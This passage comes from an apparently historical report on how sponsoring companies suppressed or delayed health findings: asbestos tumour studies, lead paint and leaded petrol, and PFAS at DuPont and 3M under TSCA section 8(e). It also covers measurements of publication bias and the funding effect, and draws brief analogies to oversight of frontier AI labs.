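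In April 1946, Gardner told Johns-Manville that somebody outside the industry should review its employees' X-rays for signs of cancer, and that he hoped to do it himself. He died that October, and the Illinois court found no reply in the record.

In September 1948 the laboratory sent its sponsors a draft report. In a paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour), the laboratory mentioned the high tumour rate but cautioned that Gardner's experimental notes described the growths as adenomas, which are benign. It promised a supplement once somebody had re-examined the slides. The sponsors did not wait for the supplement. One of them, Keasbey & Mattison, reminded Brown in its letter *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948) that the report belonged to those who had paid for it, and asked for the whole paragraph to be removed. On 11 November, over lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom,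 the companies agreed unanimously to insist on deleting every reference to cancer and tumours. The study appeared in a medical journal in January 1951 with no such references.

Brown's stated reasons for the deletion were respectable, and most of them were Gardner's own. Philip Pratt, who wrote the deleted paragraph, later testified that leaving the tumours out was scientifically correct, although by then one of the sponsors had retained him as an expert. But scientific caution doesn't explain why Brown also collected the drafts. Only one company still had a copy, and Brown told it that the others thought it "most unwise to have any copies of the draft report outstanding" if the final version differed much.

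The sponsors also didn't pay for an experiment that would settle the matter. Gardner hadn't felt able to ask them for more money. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) gives a harsher account, in which the companies became frightened and backed off once Gardner mentioned cancer. Gerrit Schepers, who visited the laboratory in 1949 and later directed it, writes that he found slides of the cancerous mice in the files, and that they were gone when he came back from a trip to Quebec. He also writes that when he put the findings in a report to the South African government, Brown flew to Johannesburg to try to retrieve it.

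According to Schepers, the laboratory ran a controlled study of 360 mice in the early 1950s for an association of Quebec mining companies. The mice that breathed asbestos were 5.7 times as likely to have tumours as the others. Nobody published the result, which matters more than the 1948 deletion because the result answered the objection that had caused Gardner's application to fail. However, this account rests largely on the memory of Schepers, who was writing forty years later and defending a predecessor he admired.

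Schepers is less convincing when he claims that most of Gardner's original tumours were malignant. Gardner's handwritten notes, which Schepers prints, describe one unmistakable cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen. They also describe three mice with nothing worse than a small adenoma, and several doubtful cases.

### The X-rays at Johns-Manville

Kenneth Smith, a doctor who joined Johns-Manville in 1944, regularly saw asbestosis among its Canadian workers and often recommended moving them to less dusty jobs. In 1949 he reported to the company on the X-rays of 708 men who worked around asbestos in Quebec. A few had signs of asbestosis but did not yet feel ill, and Smith advised against telling them. He reasoned that a man who didn't know his diagnosis "can live and work in peace and the Company can benefit" from his experience. Once the man became disabled, the company would make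 the diagnosis and submit a compensation claim.

Unlike Gardner's mouse experiments, this memo doesn't depend on an unsettled scientific question. Smith knew what the X-rays meant, and he wrote that the scarring was permanent. The men were still breathing the dust, so they could have used the diagnosis. Smith may have believed he was being kind, since doctors then withheld bad news more readily than they do now. He seems to have become uneasy later. He testified that in the early 1950s he had urged the company to put warning labels on its products, and that it refused because labels would hurt sales.

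Johns-Manville's first warning label on its bags of fibre was vague. In October 1968 it told one large customer that each bag would soon carry a caution that inhaling the material over long periods "may be harmful". Three months later it sent the same customer a position paper that named asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma.

### Lead paint and the Lead Industries Association

Lead was widely known to be poisonous. *Occupational Disease as the Bane of Workers' Lives* describes a 1921 Geneva convention on the use of white lead, then a standard paint pigment, inside buildings. The convention was about painters, and the United States never ratified it. But American doctors already knew that children were at risk too. In 1914, two Baltimore doctors had described a boy who died after chewing the paint off his crib.

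American lead producers founded the Lead Industries Association (LIA) in 1928. Its secretary, Felix Wormser, closely followed reports of poisoned children and disputed many of them, often arguing that the doctor had misdiagnosed the case. Meanwhile, the association ran campaigns promoting white lead for use in homes.

In 1943 Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, of the Children's Hospital in Boston, published a study of twenty children whom doctors had treated for lead poisoning and sent home as recovered. Nineteen were doing badly at school. Until then most doctors had assumed that a child who survived lead poisoning was cured. Felix Wormser, secretary of the Lead Industries Association, questioned whether lead had caused their problems. By later accounts, the association threatened Byers with a million-dollar lawsuit and then funded his research for years.

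The association was franker in its private letters of the 1950s than in its public statements. Manfred Bowditch, its director of health and safety, called childhood lead poisoning his major "headache". He wrote that the only real remedy was to educate "a relatively ineducable category of parents", and elsewhere he described the poisoning as a problem of slums. He acknowledged that children were being poisoned, but his account of who was at fault required nothing of the companies that had made the paint.

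### Robert Kehoe and leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the companies behind it soon looked for scientific backing. General Motors arranged for the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The bureau agreed to submit its papers before publication to Ethyl, the company formed to sell the lead additive, "for comment, criticism, and approval". In October 1924, five men who had been making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, shortly before the bureau announced reassuring results.

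A committee appointed by the Surgeon General concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but recommended that the government keep studying the question. Instead, for more than three decades, most of the research on how lead in petrol affected people came from the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which opened in 1930 with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, ran the laboratory.

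Kehoe argued that the human body had always contained some lead and could get rid of it about as fast as it came in. He saw no danger in blood levels below about 80 micrograms per decilitre. He also insisted that anyone who wanted to restrict the product should first show that it did harm. This demand was less reasonable than it sounds, because Kehoe ran the laboratory best placed to find out.

Kehoe's main error was to treat ordinary exposure as natural. He had measured lead in Mexican farmers who lived far from any cars and found a lot of it, but they ate from pottery with a lead glaze. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to measure traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. A journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. He thought it was badly wrong but recommended publishing it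 so that others could refute it.

### Who could stop publication

In most of these cases, the research sponsors could influence whether and how the results were published. They had the most power at Saranac, where they owned the results. Under the Bureau of Mines agreement, a private company could withhold approval from a government agency. The Kettering Laboratory's arrangements look milder, since at least some of its contracts let the university publish if the donor could criticise the manuscript first. Kehoe published a great deal, and his sponsors benefited mainly because few other people were doing the work.

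In 1953 Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos company, let the epidemiologist Richard Doll study deaths among its workers. The company disliked the result and tried to stop publication, and its doctor took his name off the paper. Doll had not signed away the right to publish, so the company had no veto, and he published the study in 1955. He found that men with heavy exposure to asbestos had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the causes of cancer, credits the study with finally proving the link between asbestos and lung cancer.

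Sponsors can also shape research without owning it. The Center for Public Integrity (2013) reported that Georgia-Pacific, which once sold an asbestos joint compound for finishing walls, paid for thirteen journal articles and that one of its lawyers commented on them before publication. A New York appeals court held that the communications "could have been in furtherance of a fraud", but the company denied this.

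A frontier AI lab's nearest equivalent to the Saranac agreement is a contract with an outside evaluator. The lab may need the right to remove dangerous details from the evaluator's report, but a right to approve its conclusions would be much closer to Brown's terms.

### What the courts did with the papers

The turning point in asbestos law came before the Simpson papers surfaced. Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas for 33 years when he sued its manufacturers, and he died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict in his favour and held that a manufacturer must warn the workers who use its product. It also held manufacturers "to the knowledge and skill of an expert", so they had to keep up with published research and test their own goods. Borel's lawyers could therefore win by citing medical journals, without proving what any executive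 had thought.

The Simpson papers added evidence of motive, which made punitive damages possible. In a 1978 ruling described by Common Dreams (2024), Judge Price found that the papers showed "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to downplay" the danger for fear of lawsuits. In the New Jersey case, the jury ordered Johns-Manville to pay $240,000 in punitive damages on top of compensation. The state's Supreme Court upheld the award in 1986 and repeated a lower court's description of the letters as perhaps the "most damning" evidence.

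Some courts refused to let jurors see the letters, including three federal trial judges in the Third Circuit. They excluded the letters mostly because the set looked incomplete or because they doubted how the company had stored it. The Third Circuit's appeals court held in 1991 that a jury should have decided how much weight these concerns deserved, since nobody had given any reason to think the letters were fakes.

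The documents have proved weaker as evidence of an industry-wide conspiracy. Juanita Rodarmel developed mesothelioma from fibres that her first husband had carried home on his clothes in the 1950s. She sued two companies that had never employed him or supplied the asbestos, arguing that they had conspired with his employer to hide the danger. A jury awarded her and her husband $2 million in compensation, but the Illinois Appellate Court reversed the verdict. The court accepted that there was evidence that each company had misled people independently, but found none that either had agreed with others to do so. It also held that nobody in the 1950s could reasonably have foreseen the danger from dust on clothing.

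Three years earlier, in *Dukes v. Pneumo Abex*, the same court had found similar evidence sufficient. But the stricter view has prevailed in Illinois. In *Jones v. Pneumo Abex LLC* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had let another such claim proceed. It noted that one defendant said it had won summary judgment on the same claim more than sixty times in three years.

The largest lead paint judgment came from a suit by ten Californian cities and counties under the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. In 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead hazards from homes. An appeals court upheld the core of the decision in 2017. It held the companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside houses while knowing that it would endanger children.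 Selling the paint, or failing to warn about it, would not have been enough. The court found insufficient evidence of such promotion after 1950, so it limited the order to older houses. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

In Rhode Island's case against lead paint makers, a jury found three companies liable in 2006, but the state's Supreme Court threw out the verdict two years later because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed people. The decision didn't depend on what the companies had known.

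### The dispute over hindsight

Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, the historians whose working files grew into ToxicDocs, argue in *Deceit and Denial* (2002) that the lead industry knew it was poisoning children and hid it. Barry Castleman makes a similar case about asbestos. Peter English, a paediatrician and historian at Duke University, argues instead in *Old Paint* (2001) that doctors came to understand childhood lead poisoning slowly and that the industry broadly kept pace with them. Peter Bartrip's *The Way from Dusty Death* (2001) similarly defends Turner & Newall as a company that mostly worked within the knowledge and regulations of its time.

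Lawyers have paid people on both sides. Markowitz, Rosner and Castleman have testified for plaintiffs, English has testified for lead companies, and Bartrip advised Turner & Newall's lawyers. So the fees aren't a reason to believe one side over the other, though they may help explain why both sides tend to overstate. One of Castleman's answers shows how this work affects a person's language. He replied "Probably, especially in court" when a lawyer asked whether he had ever said that in the 1950s doctors did not widely recognise mesothelioma as an asbestos disease.

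On asbestos and cancer, Castleman's best document is Brown's letter of November 1948, which records the unanimous decision to make the deletion and recalls the drafts. The other side's best document is the transcript of the cancer institute's 1944 meeting, where independent experts dismissed the results from the same mice as meaningless. A medical journal editorial, *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949), also stated that the causal question had been open until then. It cited new British figures showing that about 13% of people who died with asbestosis had lung cancer, compared with 1.3% of those with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust.

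Castleman testified that publishing the mouse tumours would have done much to settle the matter. That seems doubtful, since human evidence from Britain was already changing minds. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further and denies that there was ever a legitimate scientific debate about cancer, which is hard to reconcile with the 1944 transcript. But if Schepers is right about the later experiment, the sponsors' laboratory had strong animal evidence by about 1954 and kept it private.

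The case for concealment is much stronger for asbestosis. Johns-Manville admitted in the New Jersey litigation that it had known about the disease by the early 1930s, and the Simpson letters and Smith's memo show what it did with that knowledge. Lilienfeld argues in *The silence* (1991) that suppression by the industry and its insurers delayed warnings while millions of workers breathed the dust and hundreds of thousands died. The delay is well documented, but it is much less certain how many of those people an earlier warning would have saved, because many would have had to keep the same jobs.

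Bartrip can cite Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations, which followed a government inquiry into asbestosis, as evidence that the government knew of the hazard and that the company had rules to follow. The regulations do not excuse the company's attempt to stop Doll's paper.

On lead, Markowitz and Rosner can cite a Sherwin-Williams company magazine from 1900, which called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison". The writer was promoting zinc paint and wasn't discussing children, but the passage makes it hard to argue that the company had to wait for medical science to learn that lead was dangerous. English's best evidence is probably the voluntary standard of 1955, in which the industry agreed to limit lead in interior paint to 1%, more than twenty years before a federal ban. By then most companies had moved to other pigments for indoor use, so the standard cost them little, and it didn't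 address the paint already on walls.

English is right that nobody in the 1930s knew how little lead it takes to harm a child. Persuasive evidence came only in 1979, when Herbert Needleman measured the lead in children's baby teeth and found that children with more of it had lower IQ scores, although none had obvious symptoms. The companies that sold lead could not have warned people about an effect nobody had found, but they had also paid for much of the research that might have found it sooner.

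## The PFAS documents and the reporting duty that firms did not meet

When the asbestos companies kept Gardner's finding of tumours in mice out of print, no general American law required them to report it to the government. Chemical companies have had such a duty since January 1977. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a firm that obtains evidence that a chemical presents a substantial risk must send the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a substantial-risk notice. The PFAS files therefore show how DuPont and 3M behaved when the law required disclosure.

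From 1951 DuPont used one of these chemicals, PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. 3M supplied the PFOA, which DuPont staff usually called C8. 3M also made PFOS and related chemicals that turn into PFOS in the body. These were used in Scotchgard fabric spray, food packaging and firefighting foam. PFOA and PFOS build up in human blood.

### What section 8(e) requires

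The duty covers anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. It begins when the firm obtains information that, in the act's words, "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The firm must then tell EPA "immediately", without waiting for proof, unless it knows that the agency has already been informed. EPA used to interpret "immediately" as within 15 working days, but since 2003 it has allowed 30 calendar days.

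EPA's 1978 policy described a substantial risk as one "of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. In its answers to common questions, EPA explains that the reporting duty is binding on companies, although the guidance is not, and warns that a firm can't escape the duty through negligence or by deliberately avoiding information.

The maximum civil penalty for failing to report was $25,000 a day until early 1997, $27,500 after that and $32,500 by 2004, according to EPA's published file on the DuPont case (2013). The agency's policy reserves the full daily rate for cases where the failure directly disrupted its ability to deal with a risk. For lesser violations, it generally divides the daily amount by thirty.

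Companies can set up internal procedures for deciding what to report to EPA. According to *Reporting Requirements*, EPA's policy is that a company with such procedures should tell employees whether it passed their reports on to the agency. If it did not, it must also tell them that they have a protected right to go to EPA themselves.

### Thirty-nine documents

For *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff read all 39 documents, dated 1961 to 2006, in the UCSF library's PFAS collection. Robert Bilott had obtained them through discovery. He brought his first suit against DuPont in 1998 for a landowner, Tennant, who complained that the company had dumped sludge containing PFOA on his property. Bilott later gave the documents to filmmakers, who donated them to the library, according to UCSF's *Makers of PFAS Chemicals Covered up the Dangers* (2023).

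Gaber and colleagues checked each document for six strategies that earlier research had found in tobacco and other industries: influencing what researchers study, funding favourable research, suppressing unfavourable research, distorting public discussion, setting scientific standards, and taking favourable results straight to decision makers. A document could show more than one. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for work on PFAS toxicity published between 1940 and 2002, to establish what the public could have known. They found 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980.

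The documents contained evidence of four strategies, but no evidence that DuPont and 3M funded favourable research or took results straight to decision makers. The main strategy was suppression, which Gaber and colleagues call "the production of silence" as opposed to "the manufacture of doubt". The tobacco companies had to dispute evidence that outside scientists had already published. Far fewer outside scientists were studying PFAS, so DuPont and 3M had much less to dispute.

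By 1961, DuPont's chief of toxicology had found that low doses of Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats. In 1970, W.E. Hilton at Washington Works noted that the company's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 to be "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". Gaber and colleagues conclude that the industry had several studies showing adverse effects at least 21 years before they appeared in public findings.

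Their claim that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community is harder to defend. The forty years seem to run from Hilton's memo to 2011, when a panel of scientists linked PFOA to human illnesses including kidney and testicular cancer. But knowing that a chemical is poisonous to inhale is different from knowing that small amounts cause cancer over decades. By Gaber and colleagues' account, published animal studies were reporting liver damage in the 1980s, and 3M's medical director had published a paper in 1980 on fluorochemicals in workers' blood. And 39 documents from an opposing lawyer can't show how often the companies reported their results properly.

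3M told TIME that the paper consisted largely of documents that were already public, and that the company had previously addressed "mischaracterizations" of them. DuPont replied that the current company dates from 2019 and has never made PFOA or PFOS.

### The pregnant workers

Around 1980, DuPont and 3M sent a questionnaire about workers' pregnancies. DuPont learned of eight pregnancies among women who had worked with C8. One baby had eye defects and a single nostril, and another had defects of the eye and tear duct. A third had C8 in its cord blood. About the same time, 3M found eye defects in the foetuses of rats exposed to C8.

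In 1981 DuPont moved women away from the parts of the plant that used C8. It told employees it had no evidence that exposure had harmed anyone, and its prepared answers included "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." An earlier memo had compared C8's toxicity to table salt's.

The prepared answers date from April 1981, and EPA later treated the crucial data as available to DuPont from mid-June. So the denial may have been accurate when DuPont wrote it. But according to Gaber and colleagues, the company did not give the results to its workers or to EPA.

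Two affected babies out of eight can't prove a cause, though their defects were worryingly similar to those in the rats. EPA's case rested on the blood data, which showed PFOA passing from a mother to her foetus. The agency had previously seen this only in animals. DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted the animal data, and that the human results merely confirmed them without establishing a substantial risk. This argument is weak because the first human evidence is usually worth reporting, even when it is unsurprising.

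DuPont's position is weaker still for 1997, because EPA asked a direct question and DuPont no longer had to judge whether the risk was substantial. In May, EPA used the plant's hazardous waste permit to ask for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later and left out the 1981 data. EPA received the data on 6 March 2001, when Bilott sent it copies of what he had found.

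### The tap water near Washington Works

DuPont had been testing water around the plant since 1984. EPA's enforcement lawyers later alleged that in early June 1991 DuPont set a guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in drinking water, which the company said was only provisional. On 23 June it detected PFOA in a new well at Lubeck, less than three miles away. Three days later it began reviewing its earlier results to decide whether to notify EPA. One sample contained 3.9 parts per billion, but DuPont decided that it did not have to notify the agency.

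Its explanation was that "no health hazards exist based on the information we have". EPA and the people drinking the water couldn't check this because they didn't have that information.

EPA had made the decision easier on 20 June, six days before DuPont's review began, when it suspended its guidance on reporting widespread contamination and told companies to make "a reasonable judgement" from the act itself. It later became unclear whether EPA's 1990s audit amnesty had waived any penalty. The judge who had to interpret the agreement wrote that she was "having great difficulty making sense" of it.

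In 2000, customers in Lubeck learned from their water utility that C8 was in their water. The utility passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's exposure guidelines protected human health. Bernard Reilly, a DuPont lawyer, wrote in an email about the coming publicity that the plant recognised it "must get public first", adding "better late than never".

### Kris Hansen's blood samples

3M knew that PFOS got into its factory workers' blood. In 1997 an outside laboratory compared their blood with samples from the American Red Cross and kept finding a contaminant in the Red Cross samples, which should have been clean. Jim Johnson, a senior scientist at 3M, asked Kris Hansen, a young chemist, to check whether the laboratory had made a mistake. She found PFOS in the Red Cross blood too, and then in samples from hundreds of people at more than a dozen blood banks, according to ProPublica's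 *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024).

Her managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated. She cleaned the laboratory, tested her syringes and tubes, and repeated the work at the company that made her instruments. She finally found some samples without PFOS, in blood collected in rural China and blood drawn before 3M began producing the chemical. This showed that her equipment was not the source.

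Asking a scientist to repeat a surprising measurement is good practice, and contamination is common in this kind of work, but 3M had already made the same discovery. In the 1970s two academic scientists found a fluorochemical in human blood and asked the company whether Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M scientist, told Hansen in 1998 that he had identified the chemical as PFOS and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it.

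Hansen's notes of that conversation survive, but Newmark, by then in his mid-eighties, told ProPublica that he did not remember her or anything about PFOS. Johnson's account supports hers. He told ProPublica that he had also identified PFOS in a blood bank sample in the 1970s. He said that "it was time" when he gave Hansen the job, and that he knew she would find PFOS and document it thoroughly.

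3M also had animal results that Hansen's managers did not mention to her. In the late 1970s, a daily dose of about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats, and 4.5 milligrams per kilogram could kill a monkey within weeks. These doses were far higher than what people ordinarily take in. At a meeting in 1979, the toxicologist Harold Hodge advised 3M to find out whether its fluorochemicals were in people. He warned that "we could have a serious problem" if the levels were high and widespread and the chemicals stayed in the body for a long time. The official notes of the meeting omitted his warning.

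In May 1998 3M notified EPA that it had measured PFOS in blood from around the United States, but nobody told Hansen about the notice. 3M left out the animal studies of the 1970s and maintained that PFOS caused "no adverse effects" at the levels found in its workers.

Early the next year, she presented her findings to the chief executive, Livio DeSimone, and other senior people. By her account, they wanted to know who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed, and DeSimone appeared to fall asleep. Afterwards her manager, Dale Bacon, told her she could run only the tests a supervisor had requested and should not ask what the results meant. Bacon told ProPublica he did not remember specifics.

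3M still did better than DuPont, because it reported the blood results within about a year of Hansen's first tests. It was less candid in May 2000, when it announced it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. One executive described finding PFOS in blood banks as a "complete surprise", which is hard to reconcile with what Newmark and Johnson had found two decades earlier.

### Purdy's resignation letter

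Richard Purdy, an environmental toxicologist at 3M, thought the 1998 notice hid the most important finding. Shortly before 3M sent the notice, company scientists had found PFOS in the blood of eaglets whose only food had been fish their parents caught in remote lakes. The chemical had therefore probably spread through the food chain far from any factory. In *Rich Purdy's resignation*, Purdy (1999) wrote that the company reported only that it had found PFOS in the blood of animals, "which is true but omits the most significant information". He emailed his resignation letter to five people at 3M and two officials at EPA.

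Purdy had also used a preliminary measurement of PFOS in fishmeal to estimate the danger to sea mammals. He put the probability of harm at more than 100%, which is impossible, so he presumably meant that the animals' exposure exceeded a harmful level. 3M's section 8(e) committee wanted a validated measurement before it reconsidered his assessment. That request was reasonable, and the committee gave the work high priority, but three months later nobody had done it.

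Under section 8(e), a company has to report the information it obtains, so managers who fear the result of a measurement have a reason not to finish it. EPA's warning about deliberate avoidance is meant to prevent this, but proving that a delay was deliberate is very difficult.

Purdy also complained that 3M had told staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss the issues by email, because of how their speculations might look in legal discovery. He thought this had held back the science and discussion of the ethics. A 3M official named Zobel later told Minnesota Public Radio (2005) that he had also briefly had a stamp reading "attorney-client privilege". He said it had little effect because "We always knew everything would be transparent."

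According to FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he ‘agonized’ over PFAS chemicals in video deposition*, Purdy briefly returned to 3M and left for good in February 2000. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reports that company officials insisted they had acted promptly once they discovered the chemicals in wildlife and the general population. This claim is easier to believe if the discovery dates from 1997 rather than the 1970s.

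### What the companies paid

EPA filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004. In a December 2005 settlement, DuPont paid $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on research and on chemistry teaching in local schools. EPA (2005) announced that the penalty was the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained. DuPont's revenue from PFOA was about $1 billion a year, so the penalty equaled less than four days of that revenue. The company told the trade publication ENR that the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability".

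The settlement covered eight alleged violations, one of which happened after EPA filed its complaint. Within about four weeks of the filing, DuPont received blood test results from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from about three to twenty-five times the national average. DuPont did not report them, so Bilott sent the results to EPA that September. The agency calculated the penalty for this violation at $42,250.

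For the 1981 data alone, nearly twenty years of daily penalties added up to $183.8 million, which was less than ten weeks of PFOA revenue. EPA settled for much less because it might have lost in court on two points. If a judge had decided that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt the agency's work, the maximum would have fallen to about $6.1 million. If only the last five years before the complaint had counted, the maximum would have been about $16.6 million. No judge had ever imposed the full daily rate under section 8(e).

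3M's penalty was far smaller. The company had agreed in June 1999 to audit its own compliance, with penalties fixed in advance. When EPA asked in spring 2000 for fluorochemical studies it had not seen, 3M sent more than 1,300 by the end of the year. Over the next few years, 3M reviewed these and other files and identified 234 items for the section 8(e) docket. It paid $15,000 for each of the five that involved human data and $6,000 for each of the others. Penalties for ten other violations brought the total to $1,521,983, according to EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* of 2006. 3M's sales were then more than $20 billion a year, or more than $2 million an hour.

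3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and EPA did not independently review whether these 234 items had needed reporting, so they are not proven violations, although people sometimes cite them that way. A company that pays $6,000 per study has good reason to include doubtful cases. Even so, EPA described some of what the audit produced as "valuable, previously unreported information".

### Why the duty failed

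Section 8(e) left the decision to report to the company with the most to lose from reporting. In 1991 DuPont could decide for itself that tap water above its own guideline was not a substantial risk. EPA has since clarified the rule on contamination, but a good deal still depends on judgement. Under EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), a firm must report widespread contamination if the chemical is "known to cause serious adverse effects" and significant exposure has occurred or is likely. The chemical's "mere presence" in the environment is not enough. So if a company has kept its toxicity studies private, outsiders cannot easily challenge its view that the contamination is harmless.

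A frontier AI lab would have even more room for judgement under a rule like this. Toxicologists have long had standard ways to measure the dose that kills an animal, while AI labs agree much less on which test results show that a model is dangerous.

EPA also had no reliable way to find out what a company had left out. It learned about the 1981 data and the tap water from a private lawyer. Asking directly worked with 3M in 2000 but not with DuPont in 1997. One likely reason is that 3M had already disclosed the blood results and agreed on what it would pay for late reports, so it had less to gain from withholding studies.

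The law did have some effect. 3M's 1998 notice was incomplete, but it began the discussions with EPA that led up to the end of PFOS production. Industry submissions to EPA also increased significantly after the agency filed its complaint against DuPont. Some of these submissions fell below the threshold for a substantial-risk notice, so companies may have been reporting out of caution, but some had probably been holding information back before.

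DuPont probably worried less about the penalties than about claims for pollution and illness. One of Bilott's later cases, a class action called Leach, led to the panel that linked PFOA to disease, and the resulting injury claims had cost $670.7 million by the time Gaber and colleagues wrote. 3M settled a pollution suit by Minnesota for $850 million while denying that there was a public health issue, according to Lion's *Manufacturer Agrees to $850,000,000 Fluorochemicals Settlement*. An honest notice in 1981 or 1991 could have brought such claims much sooner, and a fine worth a few days' revenue gave DuPont very little reason to take that risk.

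## Studies that measure the gap between private and public findings

The memos in the tobacco, asbestos, lead and PFAS files show that particular people hid particular findings, but they don't show how common this was. To estimate how common it was, several groups of researchers have sorted every study or document of a given kind by the same rules and compared the results.

### Antidepressant trials

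The clearest measurement of this gap comes from the drug industry. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company registers its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency holds results that may never appear in a journal. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of twelve antidepressants and searched for a journal article matching each trial. Companies also have less room to manipulate the analyses they file with the FDA than those they publish, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a commentary on this research.

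The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug showed a statistically significant benefit, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive, or 94%, compared with 51% of all 74 trials in the FDA's analysis (American Medical News, 2008). Turner and colleagues also calculated that the published results exaggerated the drugs' effect by about a third.

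The study could not determine whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals, which tend to favor positive results, had rejected them. Journthe journals' preference is a weaker explanation for the 11 trials that changed from doubtful to successful when they were published. The FDA had all the results, so doctors and patients got a distorted picture but the regulator did not. DuPont, by contrast, kept its findings from its own regulator as well.

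Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for newer antidepressants, under the same main title. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's, and so did seven of the 15 negative ones. For negative trials, that is a large improvement on the earlier three out of 36, but doctors still did not get an accurate account of most of them.

### Who paid for the review

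Most products have no regulator with a complete file, so researchers often compare the conclusions of scientists with and without ties to an industry. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did this for tobacco in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), which covered 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. In 31 of the reviews, an author had received tobacco money or taken part in the industry's activities. Twenty-nine of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

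Two assessors rated the quality of each review article without knowing who had written it. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, topic, year and peer review, an industry tie was the only factor that predicted the conclusion. Reviews with such a tie had about 88 times the odds of concluding "not harmful". That estimate is very imprecise because only two industry-linked reviews reached the other conclusion. The true multiple could plausibly be as low as 16, which would still be a very large effect, or as high as 477.

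This is an example of what researchers call the funding effect, the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that favour the funder. It is especially striking here because the reviewers were summarising much the same published research, so differences in the evidence can't easily explain their disagreement. This doesn't mean that anyone lied, because a company can get the same result by funding people who already doubt that its product is harmful, so that they write more than they otherwise would. Barnes and Bero compared published articles, so we can't tell from their result whether the tobacco companies were also hiding research of their own.

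### Exxon's private and public positions

In 2015 journalists published internal documents in which Exxon's scientists had warned about global warming since the late 1970s. Exxon complained of "deliberately cherry-picked statements" and challenged people to read all the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) responded with *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, a study of 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company the two formed in 1999. The documents were 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the New York Times that read like opinion pieces. The study coded whether each one accepted or doubted that climate change was real and caused by people.

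Among the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the peer-reviewed publications accepted it. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. One author coded all the documents. Both authors coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on 89% of the overall verdicts.

The 80% figure depends heavily on how Supran and Oreskes treated early doubt. Because doubt was reasonable while the science was young, they excused doubts about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about the cause in documents up to 1995. Nearly all the internal papers fall within the first period. Without this allowance, only 17% of them plainly accept human-caused warming, while 61% mix acceptance with doubt and 22% express only doubt. The allowance is defensible, but anyone who sees only "80% against 12%" will think Exxon's scientists were surer than they were.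 The peer-reviewed papers make a better comparison, because many appeared in the same years as the advertorials and still contradicted them.

Vijay Swarup, Exxon's vice president of research and development, replied in the same journal in 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he objected that Greenpeace had picked the advertorials, which were a tiny share of those Mobil had run. He also objected that Supran and Oreskes had compared Exxon's internal documents with advertisements by Mobil, then a separate company.

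Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) and in an *Addendum* (2020) to the original study. They reviewed 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with the climate. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the first sample. The original selection may therefore have been slightly unfair to the company, but not enough to change the conclusion.

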